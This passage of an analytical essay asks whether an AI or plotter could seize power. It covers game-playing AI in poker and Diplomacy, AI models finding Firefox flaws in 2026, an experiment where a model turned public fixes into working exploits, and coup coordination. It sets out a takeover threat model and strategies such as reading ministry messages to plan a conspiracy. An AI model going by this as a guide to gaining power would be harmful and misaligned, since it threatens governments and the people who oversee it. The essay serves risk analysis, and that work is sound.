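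Leading programs have mostly avoided this risk. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm pointed out that every superhuman program for a two-player zero-sum game had been built by trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect opponents' weaknesses. They added that, outside small games, methods for exploiting opponents had to observe too many hands to compete with human ability.

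Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their program reads a record of all its earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against versions of itself and against hand-written opponents with obvious flaws, such as one that nearly always raises. They tested it on Leduc hold'em, which uses six cards, and Kuhn poker, which uses three. The table gives its winnings in big blinds per hand:

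| Game and opponents | With the record of earlier hands | With the record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new flawed opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new flawed opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, about half of AlphaExploitem's winnings came from studying the opponent. The program also nearly broke even against a fixed equilibrium strategy, but this is weak evidence of safety, because even someone who always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an equilibrium player. Training an opponent specifically to beat AlphaExploitem would be a better test. The flawed opponents didn't adapt to the program either, and Murgoci and colleagues warn that suitable flawed opponents may be harder to write for full Texas hold'em.

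### Why an equilibrium guarantees nothing among many players

In a game with more than two players, someone who has calculated an equilibrium strategy can still do badly. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium. Three sellers on a clock face could stand at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If each has a different arrangement in mind, they might end up at 12, 5 and 10, with two of them only two hours apart instead of four.

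Playing an equilibrium strategy also doesn't protect a player against two others who act together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied a game in which three players each secretly name one of the others. If two name each other, they take a chip from the third and split it. If A and B always name each other, C loses a chip every round whatever C does. All three are playing equilibrium strategies, since none of them can gain by switching alone. More computing power wouldn't help C, but C might win A over by offering more than half of the chip they would take from B.

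### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, had no theoretical guarantee when it played professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It had first developed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During a match, it mostly followed that strategy in the first round of betting, and in later rounds it searched for a better one for its current situation. It considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and did not adapt to the habits of individual opponents.

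According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five players at a time from a group of 15 professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million in tournaments. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a standard error of 25 mbb. A program no better than its opponents would do that well about 3% of the time. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that the program would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar.

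The professionals could recognise Pluribus's alias from one game to the next and look for patterns in its play, and its strategy never adapted to theirs. It may have had weaknesses as large as those Lisý and Bowling found in two-player programs, but the professionals could only watch it play, while Lisý and Bowling's attacker could look up its target's strategy. Pluribus also faced little risk from a coalition, because the rules of poker forbid players to work together.

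### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one unit, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's units can support another's, and winning without help is very hard. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves.

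*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though these players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. But DORA was still very exploitable, since a program trained only to beat it won 90.5% of games.

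DORA did much worse in the seven-player game. Playing alone against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, it scored 11%, below an equal share of 14.3%. (SearchBot had ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020).) But a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA that differed only in its random starting point. Each version scored less than 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other.

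Each group had probably settled on its own conventions. If two allies want to attack a province, one must move in while the other supports the move. Either ally can take either role, but the attack fails if both choose the same one. DORA had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, and much of what it learned was useless with other players.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, adds a model of human players to the training. The program, Diplodocus, starts with a network that imitates moves from human games. It models the other players as looking for good moves but reluctant, to varying degrees, to stray from what people usually do. Diplodocus itself strays more freely, which lets it take advantage of its predictions about the other players.

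The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. They also entered DORA and BRBot, a program that had learned an approximate best response to the imitation network. Each game had one program and six people:

| Program | What it expects of other players | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Strong but human-like play | 27% | 1 |
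| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players less bound by human habits | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Exactly what the imitation network predicts | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Play like its own | 13% | 32 |

These scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the order of the top three programs could be luck. But in a larger set of games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot only 18%. BRBot, the closest to a pure exploiter, probably fell behind because the imitation network blunders more often than people do, so BRBot had learned to profit from mistakes that its real opponents didn't make.

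Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including private messages. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the program predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses moves for itself and for the player it is talking to, and a language model writes a message that fits them. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero bases its messages on the moves it has planned for that turn. This makes Cicero easier to work with but risks warning a player it is about to attack.

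Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Language models in 2026

Cicero's language model was trained specifically for one game. General-purpose language models were still behind dedicated poker programs in the spring of 2026. Murgoci and colleagues cite a benchmark from the poker-training company GTO Wizard and report that these models did especially poorly against equilibrium play. Models have improved quickly since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

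A language model can also write a program to play for it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (September 2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite the code of a search method that can play many different games. The researchers used automated matches to choose which versions to develop further. On more than 400 games and simulated environments, the resulting methods ranked at or near the top when compared with 15 established methods given the same computing budget. These rankings measure strength against other search methods, not exploitability. Li and colleagues note that methods designed to minimise exploitability usually don't scale to games with many players.

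Rubin also used AI-written code, for a simulator that ran 443 times as many games per second as the standard one. Playing a new game adequately is therefore becoming easier, as long as somebody can write down its rules, which is possible for card games but not for a struggle over a country.

### Coalitions against a leader

Pluribus, Diplodocus and Cicero support the claim that an attacker need not solve the game, because all three did well against several skilled people at once without an equilibrium guarantee. Diplomacy is a closer model of seizing power than poker, because its players can ally against whoever is ahead. According to the 2022 tournament paper, draws are common among experienced players because they often cooperate to stop anyone from reaching the 18 centres needed to win.

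Such a coalition has an advantage in numbers. Winning takes a majority, so once players control all 34 centres, the other players together hold at least as many as the leader until the leader wins. A leader with 14 units faces 20. But if the others keep half their units at home because they don't trust one another, only 10 are left to stop the leader. A player who wants to win therefore needs opponents who stay divided or notice the danger too late.

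The experiments also made it harder for people to join forces against the AI. Participants in the Diplodocus tournament knew that one player in each game was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour, rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Cicero also played anonymously. People could gang up on a winning player, but they could not single out the AI for being an AI. A group or an AI system that openly tries to take over a country does not have this protection, although one that hides its aims might.

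Even under these conditions, the best program's average score was only about twice an equal share, and several people in the tournament scored nearly as well. By comparison, the adversary that beat KataGo won 97% of its games. The comparison is rough because the games and scoring differ, but it suggests that a player can have an advantage over each opponent separately without controlling all of them.

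Cicero's developers also had records of 125,261 games that people had played under the same rules on one website. No comparable record exists of how a country's officers, officials and judges respond to an attempt to seize power, and most of them will never have faced one. A language model learns about people from far more text than Cicero's developers had, which may partly make up for this. DORA's results show how badly a program can do when it predicts people wrongly. It beat some of the best players in the world one at a time, but finished 32nd out of 43 when it had to work with people whose behavior it couldn't predict well.

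## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

A computer program is much easier to study than a group of Diplomacy players. Anyone with a copy can attack it in private as often as they like, and unlike the players, it can't form alliances. In 2026 AI companies used their models to search some of the most widely used programs for flaws, and the programs' developers published what the models found and how much work the repairs took. These reports are the best available evidence for testing the third claim, that defenders can't remove weaknesses as easily as attackers find them.

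A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the user wouldn't allow, such as reading private files. An exploit is a working method for using one. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's developers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

### The searches of Firefox

The fullest record is for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, which has about 200 million users. Its code is public, and people around the world have reviewed and tested it for more than two decades, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. In February 2026 Anthropic searched it with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model found 22 security flaws in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports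 in total, most of them about ordinary bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

In April an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, is enough to trigger a high-severity flaw. Mozilla released fixes for 423 security flaws that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. By Mozilla's breakdown, AI models had found roughly 345 of the 423.

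The twelvefold increase, from 22 to 271, reflects both a better model and a better way of using it. Until a few months earlier, AI-written reports had mostly wasted developers' time, because anyone could produce a plausible report with little effort, and refuting it was slow. Mozilla then built a system that has the model write and run a test for each possible flaw and discards any it can't reproduce. Developers can check a working test quickly.

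An attacker usually needs several flaws in a row to break in through Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers. Mozilla doesn't check which flaws attackers could use. It assumes that any serious flaw might be usable, which leaves more time for finding and fixing others. Anthropic did test this for one component of the browser, using flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, so the model that helped Mozilla so much in April would have helped an attacker too.

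Some of Firefox's defences held. Researchers had previously reported several ways out of the sandbox that all relied on the same feature of the browser. Mozilla changed the design to block the whole approach instead of fixing each flaw separately. It later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this approach many times and failed. KataGo's developers never found a comparable change, so they had to train the program against one kind of loop after another.

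### Why Mozilla thinks defenders can win

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, argues that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one flaw in a program too large for anyone to check completely. Browser makers had quietly given up on removing every flaw. They aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would not use them casually.

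Automatic tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. This gap favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert labour finding a single flaw, while defenders couldn't spend that long on every one. Mozilla argues that AI closes the gap by making every flaw take little labour to find.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a browser has 500 flaws and each takes $100,000 worth of expert time to find. An attacker who needs one flaw pays $100,000, while a defender who needs to find them all pays $50 million. If AI cuts the price to $1,000 per flaw, the attacker pays $1,000 and the defender pays $500,000. The defender still has to find 500 times as many flaws as the attacker, but can now afford to, and once it has fixed them all, the attacker has none left to find.

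Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite," a claim that The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. This must be true of any fixed program, since a limited amount of code can contain only so many mistakes. Mozilla's more important claim is that defenders can now find them all. It had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to remain true because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about. But Mozilla observed only one model in one month, and a later model might find stranger flaws. Mozilla also warns that the argument could fail if AI writes so much of a program that people no longer understand it.

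The invented numbers also leave out the defender's cost of fixing flaws and the possibility that the last flaw costs more to find than the first.

### After April

In May, Mozilla said that Firefox still had flaws it hadn't found. By November, OpenAI had found many more using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought.

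The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 may not mean that Firefox is running out of them. A smaller or less thorough search would also find fewer, and some of the 81 may be in code that programmers added after April. Other figures give little sign that the flaws are running out. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in a single release in late October, more than Mozilla would have made in five months of 2025.

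Such counts are a rough guide at best. Mozilla used to group many of the flaws it found internally under one entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but now gives each flaw its own entry. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), two members of Mozilla's security team, warn that the number of entries doesn't reliably measure security, because companies don't have to list flaws they discover themselves.

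Mozilla's Firefox engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the spring campaign. The number of fixes seems to have grown faster than the effort, so each fix probably takes less work than before, though the figures cover different periods. Google's Chrome browser set its own record in June with 429 fixes.

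Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is moving at a pace that lets engineers repair flaws before criminals use them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned in November that the flood of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. A fix that crashes Firefox for even one user in a hundred would affect two million people, while an exploit that crashes half the time may still be good enough for an attacker.

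### From a published fix to a safe computer

A fix to the code protects users only once it reaches their machines. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists the steps for Chrome: somebody finds the flaw, the security team assesses it, a programmer fixes it, the company releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. Firefox and much of Chrome are open source, meaning anyone can read the code, so a fix often becomes public before the update that contains it. Security engineers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the *patch gap*.

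During the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix. Mozilla keeps the details of a flaw private until most users have updated, but it can't hide a change to public code. In effect, the defender has made a move that the attacker can study before responding.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which the research group Epoch AI tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The researchers used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. For each Firefox release, they gave the model only information that was public when the release came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. They ran all the tests in an offline copy of the real environment.

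GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company's safeguards blocked the work, but the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and running preliminary trials, which comes to at least $17,000 per release. If an attacker kept using the same setup, the average cost would gradually fall toward $1,000.

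The six successes also weren't independent tests, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same unpublished second flaw. The published flaw alone wasn't enough to get past Firefox's protections. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder, at least until somebody finds a replacement. They spent about as much on attacking Chrome and failed, but they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. The poker experiments support their caution about failed attacks.

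Releasing updates faster gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix is published, and both browsers now release updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next weekly update, one published at a random moment would wait three and a half days on average. An attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would finish before the update for about five fixes in seven, and one who needed 12 hours would finish in time for about thirteen in fourteen. Once the update is out, users still have to restart their browsers to apply it. Ament and colleagues therefore also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Keeping all of a program's code secret would help less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out from a finished program what its programmers changed.

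The experiment also suggests that giving defenders the best models first may give them a few months to remove flaws before freely available models can find them. OpenAI lets only approved customers use GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, four months after Mozilla's first Mythos results. GLM 5.3 may well be weaker than Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws, but it succeeded in the experiment with published fixes to guide it.

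### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A defender who finds and fixes a flaw hurts an attacker only if the attacker was using the same flaw. Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people discover the same flaw, and their estimates were quite different.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years before public disclosure.

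The estimates differ partly because the two studies counted different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues counted reported flaws, many of them fairly easy to find, while the RAND collection contained flaws that experts had chosen to keep and use. On either estimate, a defender who fixed every flaw that outsiders found in a year would leave most of an attacker's secret collection intact.

AI may have raised these rates of rediscovery, because attackers and defenders now search with similar models. Two days before a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Several of them may have been counting on the same flaw, though teams also withdraw for other reasons. If rediscovery has become this common, defenders who search thoroughly and fix what they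 find now stop many attackers at once.

### Each new flaw may cost more than the last

In the numbers used to illustrate Mozilla's argument, every flaw had the same price. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, 2020) analysed tests of almost 300 open-source programs and found that in fuzz testing, which relies on partly random inputs, each new flaw can require many more machines. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same flaws in half the time, but finding one *more* flaw in the same time may also require twice as many. At that rate, finding ten more would take about a thousand times as many machines.

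This is because random testing first finds the flaws that many inputs trigger, leaving flaws that fewer and fewer inputs trigger. That makes it hard for a defender to find every flaw, but even harder for a later attacker to find a new one. Someone attacking a program that its makers have already tested on a thousand machines might need two thousand to find anything new. This is one of the few cases where the amount of computation needed protects a defender who has simply searched first.

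Software that has withstood one method of search can still be vulnerable to another. Firefox's makers had run fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs, for years, yet AI models found flaws in it that were 15 and 20 years old. Google found one in Chrome that was more than 13 years old, and OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Random inputs rarely reached these flaws, but a system that can reason about code evidently can find them. If each new generation of models similarly makes old flaws easy to find, defenders have to repeat the search with each one, preferably before attackers get it.

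### Estimating how many flaws are left

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. The same method can estimate how many flaws a program has, if two groups search the same version independently.

Suppose each group finds 100 flaws, and 50 of them are the same. The second group has found half of the flaws that the first group found. If it found half of *all* the flaws, there must be 200. The two groups have found 150 different flaws between them (100 + 100 − 50), so about 50 remain. In general, the estimated total is the first group's finds multiplied by the second group's and divided by the number they share. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

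| Flaws found by both groups | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 | 120 | 5 |
| 50 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 20 | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 195 | 1,805 |

These estimates are too low if both groups miss the same kinds of flaw. Suppose the program has 300 flaws, and neither group's model can recognise 100 of them. If each group finds a random half of the other 200, the groups will again report 100 each, with 50 in common. The estimate will still be 50 remaining flaws, when there are actually 150.

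This can happen even if each group has some chance of finding every flaw. Suppose there are 100 easy flaws, each of which a group has an 80% chance of finding, and 400 hard ones with a 5% chance each. Each group finds about 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. They share about 64 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, so the estimated total is 10,000 divided by 65, or about 154. The groups have found 135 different flaws, so they will conclude that about 19 are left, when there are actually 365. A large overlap can mean that the program has few flaws left, or only that both groups are good at finding the same ones. Models trained on similar data by similar methods probably miss many of the same flaws.

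The error can go the other way if the groups divide the work. Two groups that search different parts of the browser will find none of the same flaws, even if the browser has only a few.

The published Firefox results can't give such an estimate, because Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws from April long before OpenAI announced its 81, and a search can't rediscover a fixed flaw. In a fair test, two groups would use different methods to search the same frozen version without sharing their results. SiliconANGLE reports one comparison of this kind, in which OpenAI's coding system flagged patterns that matched four of six flaws that later appeared in the public catalogue for dnsmasq, a small networking program. That is about two-thirds, but with only six cases, the true proportion of such flaws that the system finds could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

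### Programs that keep changing

Even a perfect count would soon be outdated, because programmers add new flaws along with new features. Suppose they add 20 a month, and the defender finds and fixes 10% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at around 200, since 10% of 200 is 20. Doubling the rate to 20% would halve the number to 100, but no rate below 100% would bring it to zero.

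Checking new code before release helps more. If the defender caught 90% of new flaws at that point, only two a month would get through, and the number of flaws would settle at 20 without any more searching. Mozilla plans to have AI examine each change as programmers submit it. Formal verification can go further and rule out whole classes of flaws in the most important parts of a program. So it may be possible to remove every flaw of one kind from one piece of code, but a browser that changes every week will probably always have some flaws. Its security depends on whether an attacker can find enough of them to get through all the layers of defense before the defender finds them.

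### Which defenders can keep up

Mozilla and Google are now well placed to disprove the third claim for their own programs. They can search the code before attackers see it, they have engineers to fix what they find, and they can send an update to almost every user within days. AI companies have given Mozilla free use of their best models. In OpenAI's own tests, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor the general model it is based on could break into the fully hardened targets. As the Epoch experiment shows, the remaining danger to a well-funded browser comes mostly from the patch gap, which the company can shorten by changing how it publishes fixes.

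Volunteers who maintain a small open-source program are in a harder position. In February Anthropic's model found more than 500 unknown flaws across open-source projects, and OpenAI has since sent 304 critical findings to the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Linux has many paid developers, but plenty of widely used programs depend on one or two people. Someone who can repair five flaws a week needs twenty weeks to deal with a hundred reports, and during that time anyone else with a similar model could find the same flaws. The third claim is therefore largely true of such projects today, though money and labour could change this. According to InternetUA, OpenAI now includes tests and proposed fixes with its reports to Mozilla, which leaves Mozilla much less to do. OpenAI also arranged for Trail of Bits, a security company, to work on 19 projects.

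Better searching by defenders makes a computer that nobody updates less safe, because each published fix reveals to attackers a flaw that the computer will always have. Examples include an old router or a hospital machine that runs only on outdated software. The third claim is true of these systems almost by definition, and the remaining protections are to disconnect them or put something better defended in front of them. There will also be many of them. If even 1% of Firefox's users are slow to update, that is two million people.

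A power-seeker who can choose among all these targets would usually avoid the browser with a hundred engineers working on it. Someone who needs to break into a particular ministry or power company has fewer options. Breaking into two million neglected home computers would give an attacker passwords, money and perhaps enough machines to knock websites offline, but few of those computers are used to issue orders that people follow.

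An intruder who controls the right computer still doesn't control the organisation that owns it. Intruders who took over a broadcaster's website wouldn't control its newsroom, and the broadcaster could take the site offline while engineers fixed it. A ministry that discovers an intruder can disconnect its network, restore its records from a copy and give orders by telephone, though badly and slowly, as long as its staff accept the minister's authority. Operators can run many power stations by hand. An intruder's power lasts longer where a computer acts without human involvement, for example by moving money or controlling weapons, and the danger grows as organisations hand more decisions to software.

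Information may be the most useful thing an intruder can steal from a government. A plotter who reads every message in a defence ministry can learn which commanders resent the government and which of them trust one another, without risking exposure by approaching them. That removes much of the uncertainty that makes a conspiracy hard to plan, though the commanders would still have to decide whom to obey.

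## The historical record of coups

Officers have had to decide whom to obey in hundreds of attempted coups since the Second World War. These attempts are the most direct evidence on the fourth claim, that the weaknesses attackers find are enough to gain power, because a successful coup may leave a few hundred people giving orders to a whole country.

### Luttwak and Singh

The best-known account of how plotters seize power is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). In Luttwak's definition, which Quinlivan (1999) quotes in *Coup-Proofing*, a coup starts with the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take the rest of the state away from the government. This is possible in modern states because soldiers and officials routinely carry out any order that reaches them from the right office through the usual channels.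 Someone who controls a few of those offices can use an organisation of hundreds of thousands of people without persuading or defeating most of them.

Luttwak treats the night of the coup much like a battle, which the side with better planning, secrecy and speed will probably win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects this view in *Seizing Power* (2014), which the historian Danny Orbach reviews in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Both sides want to rule the country without damaging it, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. Singh also rejects the idea that a coup is a kind of election in which officers support whoever they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their politics had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, partly for their own sake and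 partly for their soldiers' sake.

### A game for two officers

Singh therefore analyses a coup as a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to make the same choice as the others. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies it as the "battle of the sexes", a standard example about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The payoffs below are invented. Officer A sympathises with the plotters and officer B with the government, and A's payoff comes first:

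| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A stays loyal** | −10, −10 | 1, 3 |

As with the two garrison commanders earlier, both joining and both staying loyal are equilibria, because an officer who switched alone would end up with −10. (In a third equilibrium both officers choose at random, and they end up on opposite sides about half the time.)

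Which of these happens depends on what each officer expects the other to do. Let *p* be how likely B thinks A is to join. Joining then earns B an average of *p* − 10(1 − *p*), and staying loyal earns −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Joining is better if *p* is above 13/24, or about 54%. For A, the same calculation gives 11/24, or about 46%. So even an officer who supports the government will join a coup if the other officer seems slightly more likely than not to join.

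The worse it is to end up on opposite sides, the less the officers' own politics matter:

| Payoff to each officer if they end up on opposite sides | A joins if B's chance of joining is above | B joins if A's chance of joining is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| −10 | 46% | 54% |
| −100 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

When fighting would be a disaster, supporters and opponents of a coup behave almost identically. This fits what Ghanaian officers told Singh.

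### Moving expectations

Finding an equilibrium among many players can be intractable in general, but coup plotters already know the two that matter to them, one in which everyone obeys the government and one in which everyone obeys the plotters. They have to move the army from the first to the second, and they don't need majority support to do it. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson describes a plot backed by a tenth of the army while two-thirds still favour the government. The plot can succeed if the loyal majority don't know they are a majority and it is dangerous for them to ask one another.

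This is the main reason plotters hurry to seize a broadcaster. Suppose an officer thinks at midnight that there is a 20% chance that most other commanders will join. At two in the morning, a general announces on national radio that the armed forces have taken over. The officer reckons that the plotters would have managed this 90% of the time if most commanders were joining, and 15% of the time if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that most will join becomes

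(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6.

In the game above, 60% is enough for either officer to join. An hour without a reply from the government would raise that figure. The broadcast also reaches every commander at once, and each knows that the others have heard it, which private telephone calls can't achieve.

Orbach reports Singh's conclusion that plotters who get on the air should claim that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, instead of arguing that their cause is just. The claim can become true if people believe it. Davidson mentions a version that needs no radio station. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think the others support it.

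This takes little computation, but it requires people whom soldiers find believable, and Singh's statistics suggest that these are usually generals. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by mid-ranking or junior officers, who have fewer connections and less influence over what the rest of the army hears.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive, and count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and only 12 were in Europe.

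The pattern has changed little since. By 2023 the list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 in July 2026. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August, and they warn that substantial revisions are coming.

A success rate of one half is startlingly high for a crime that can end in a firing squad. But it is the success rate of plots that got as far as an open attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours of plots, because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. (When they checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, they rejected almost two-thirds. In 167 cases nobody had openly tried to take power.) The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does list conspiracies, and its figures for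 1945 to early 2026 show how much they matter:

| Kind of event | Number | Successes as a share of this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Realised coups | 472 | 100% |
| Attempts that failed | 408 | 54% |
| Conspiracies that never became attempts | 281 | 41% |

Even 41% is probably far too high, because it omits plots that the plotters dropped and nobody discovered. If three plots never got that far for every one that led to a coup attempt, only about one plot in eight would succeed.

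Plotters also choose their moment. They strike when the president is abroad or the army hasn't been paid, and they wait if the signs are bad. The recorded success rate therefore doesn't measure how a plot would do against an average government on an average day. Even so, half of attempts fail. Some plotters may have known the odds were poor and gone ahead because they were about to be arrested, but many must have misjudged what other officers would do.

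A coup can meet the seven-day rule without securing power in the fuller sense, which requires people to keep obeying. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through much of society. The count also excludes self-coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on their power. Davidson considers these the greater danger in established democracies, where military coups are very rare, and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. The head of state there filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists over many years.

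### Three failures and a success

On 23 February 1981, about 200 Civil Guards under Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero stormed the Spanish parliament and took the deputies and the government hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The plotters had captured almost every leading politician in Spain, but they also needed the support of other officers, who were waiting to hear from King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief. The plotters exploited these officers' uncertainty about the king's position by claiming to have his support. The king telephoned the regional commanders to deny it, and after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Milans del Bosch withdrew the tanks, and Tejero surrendered the next day.

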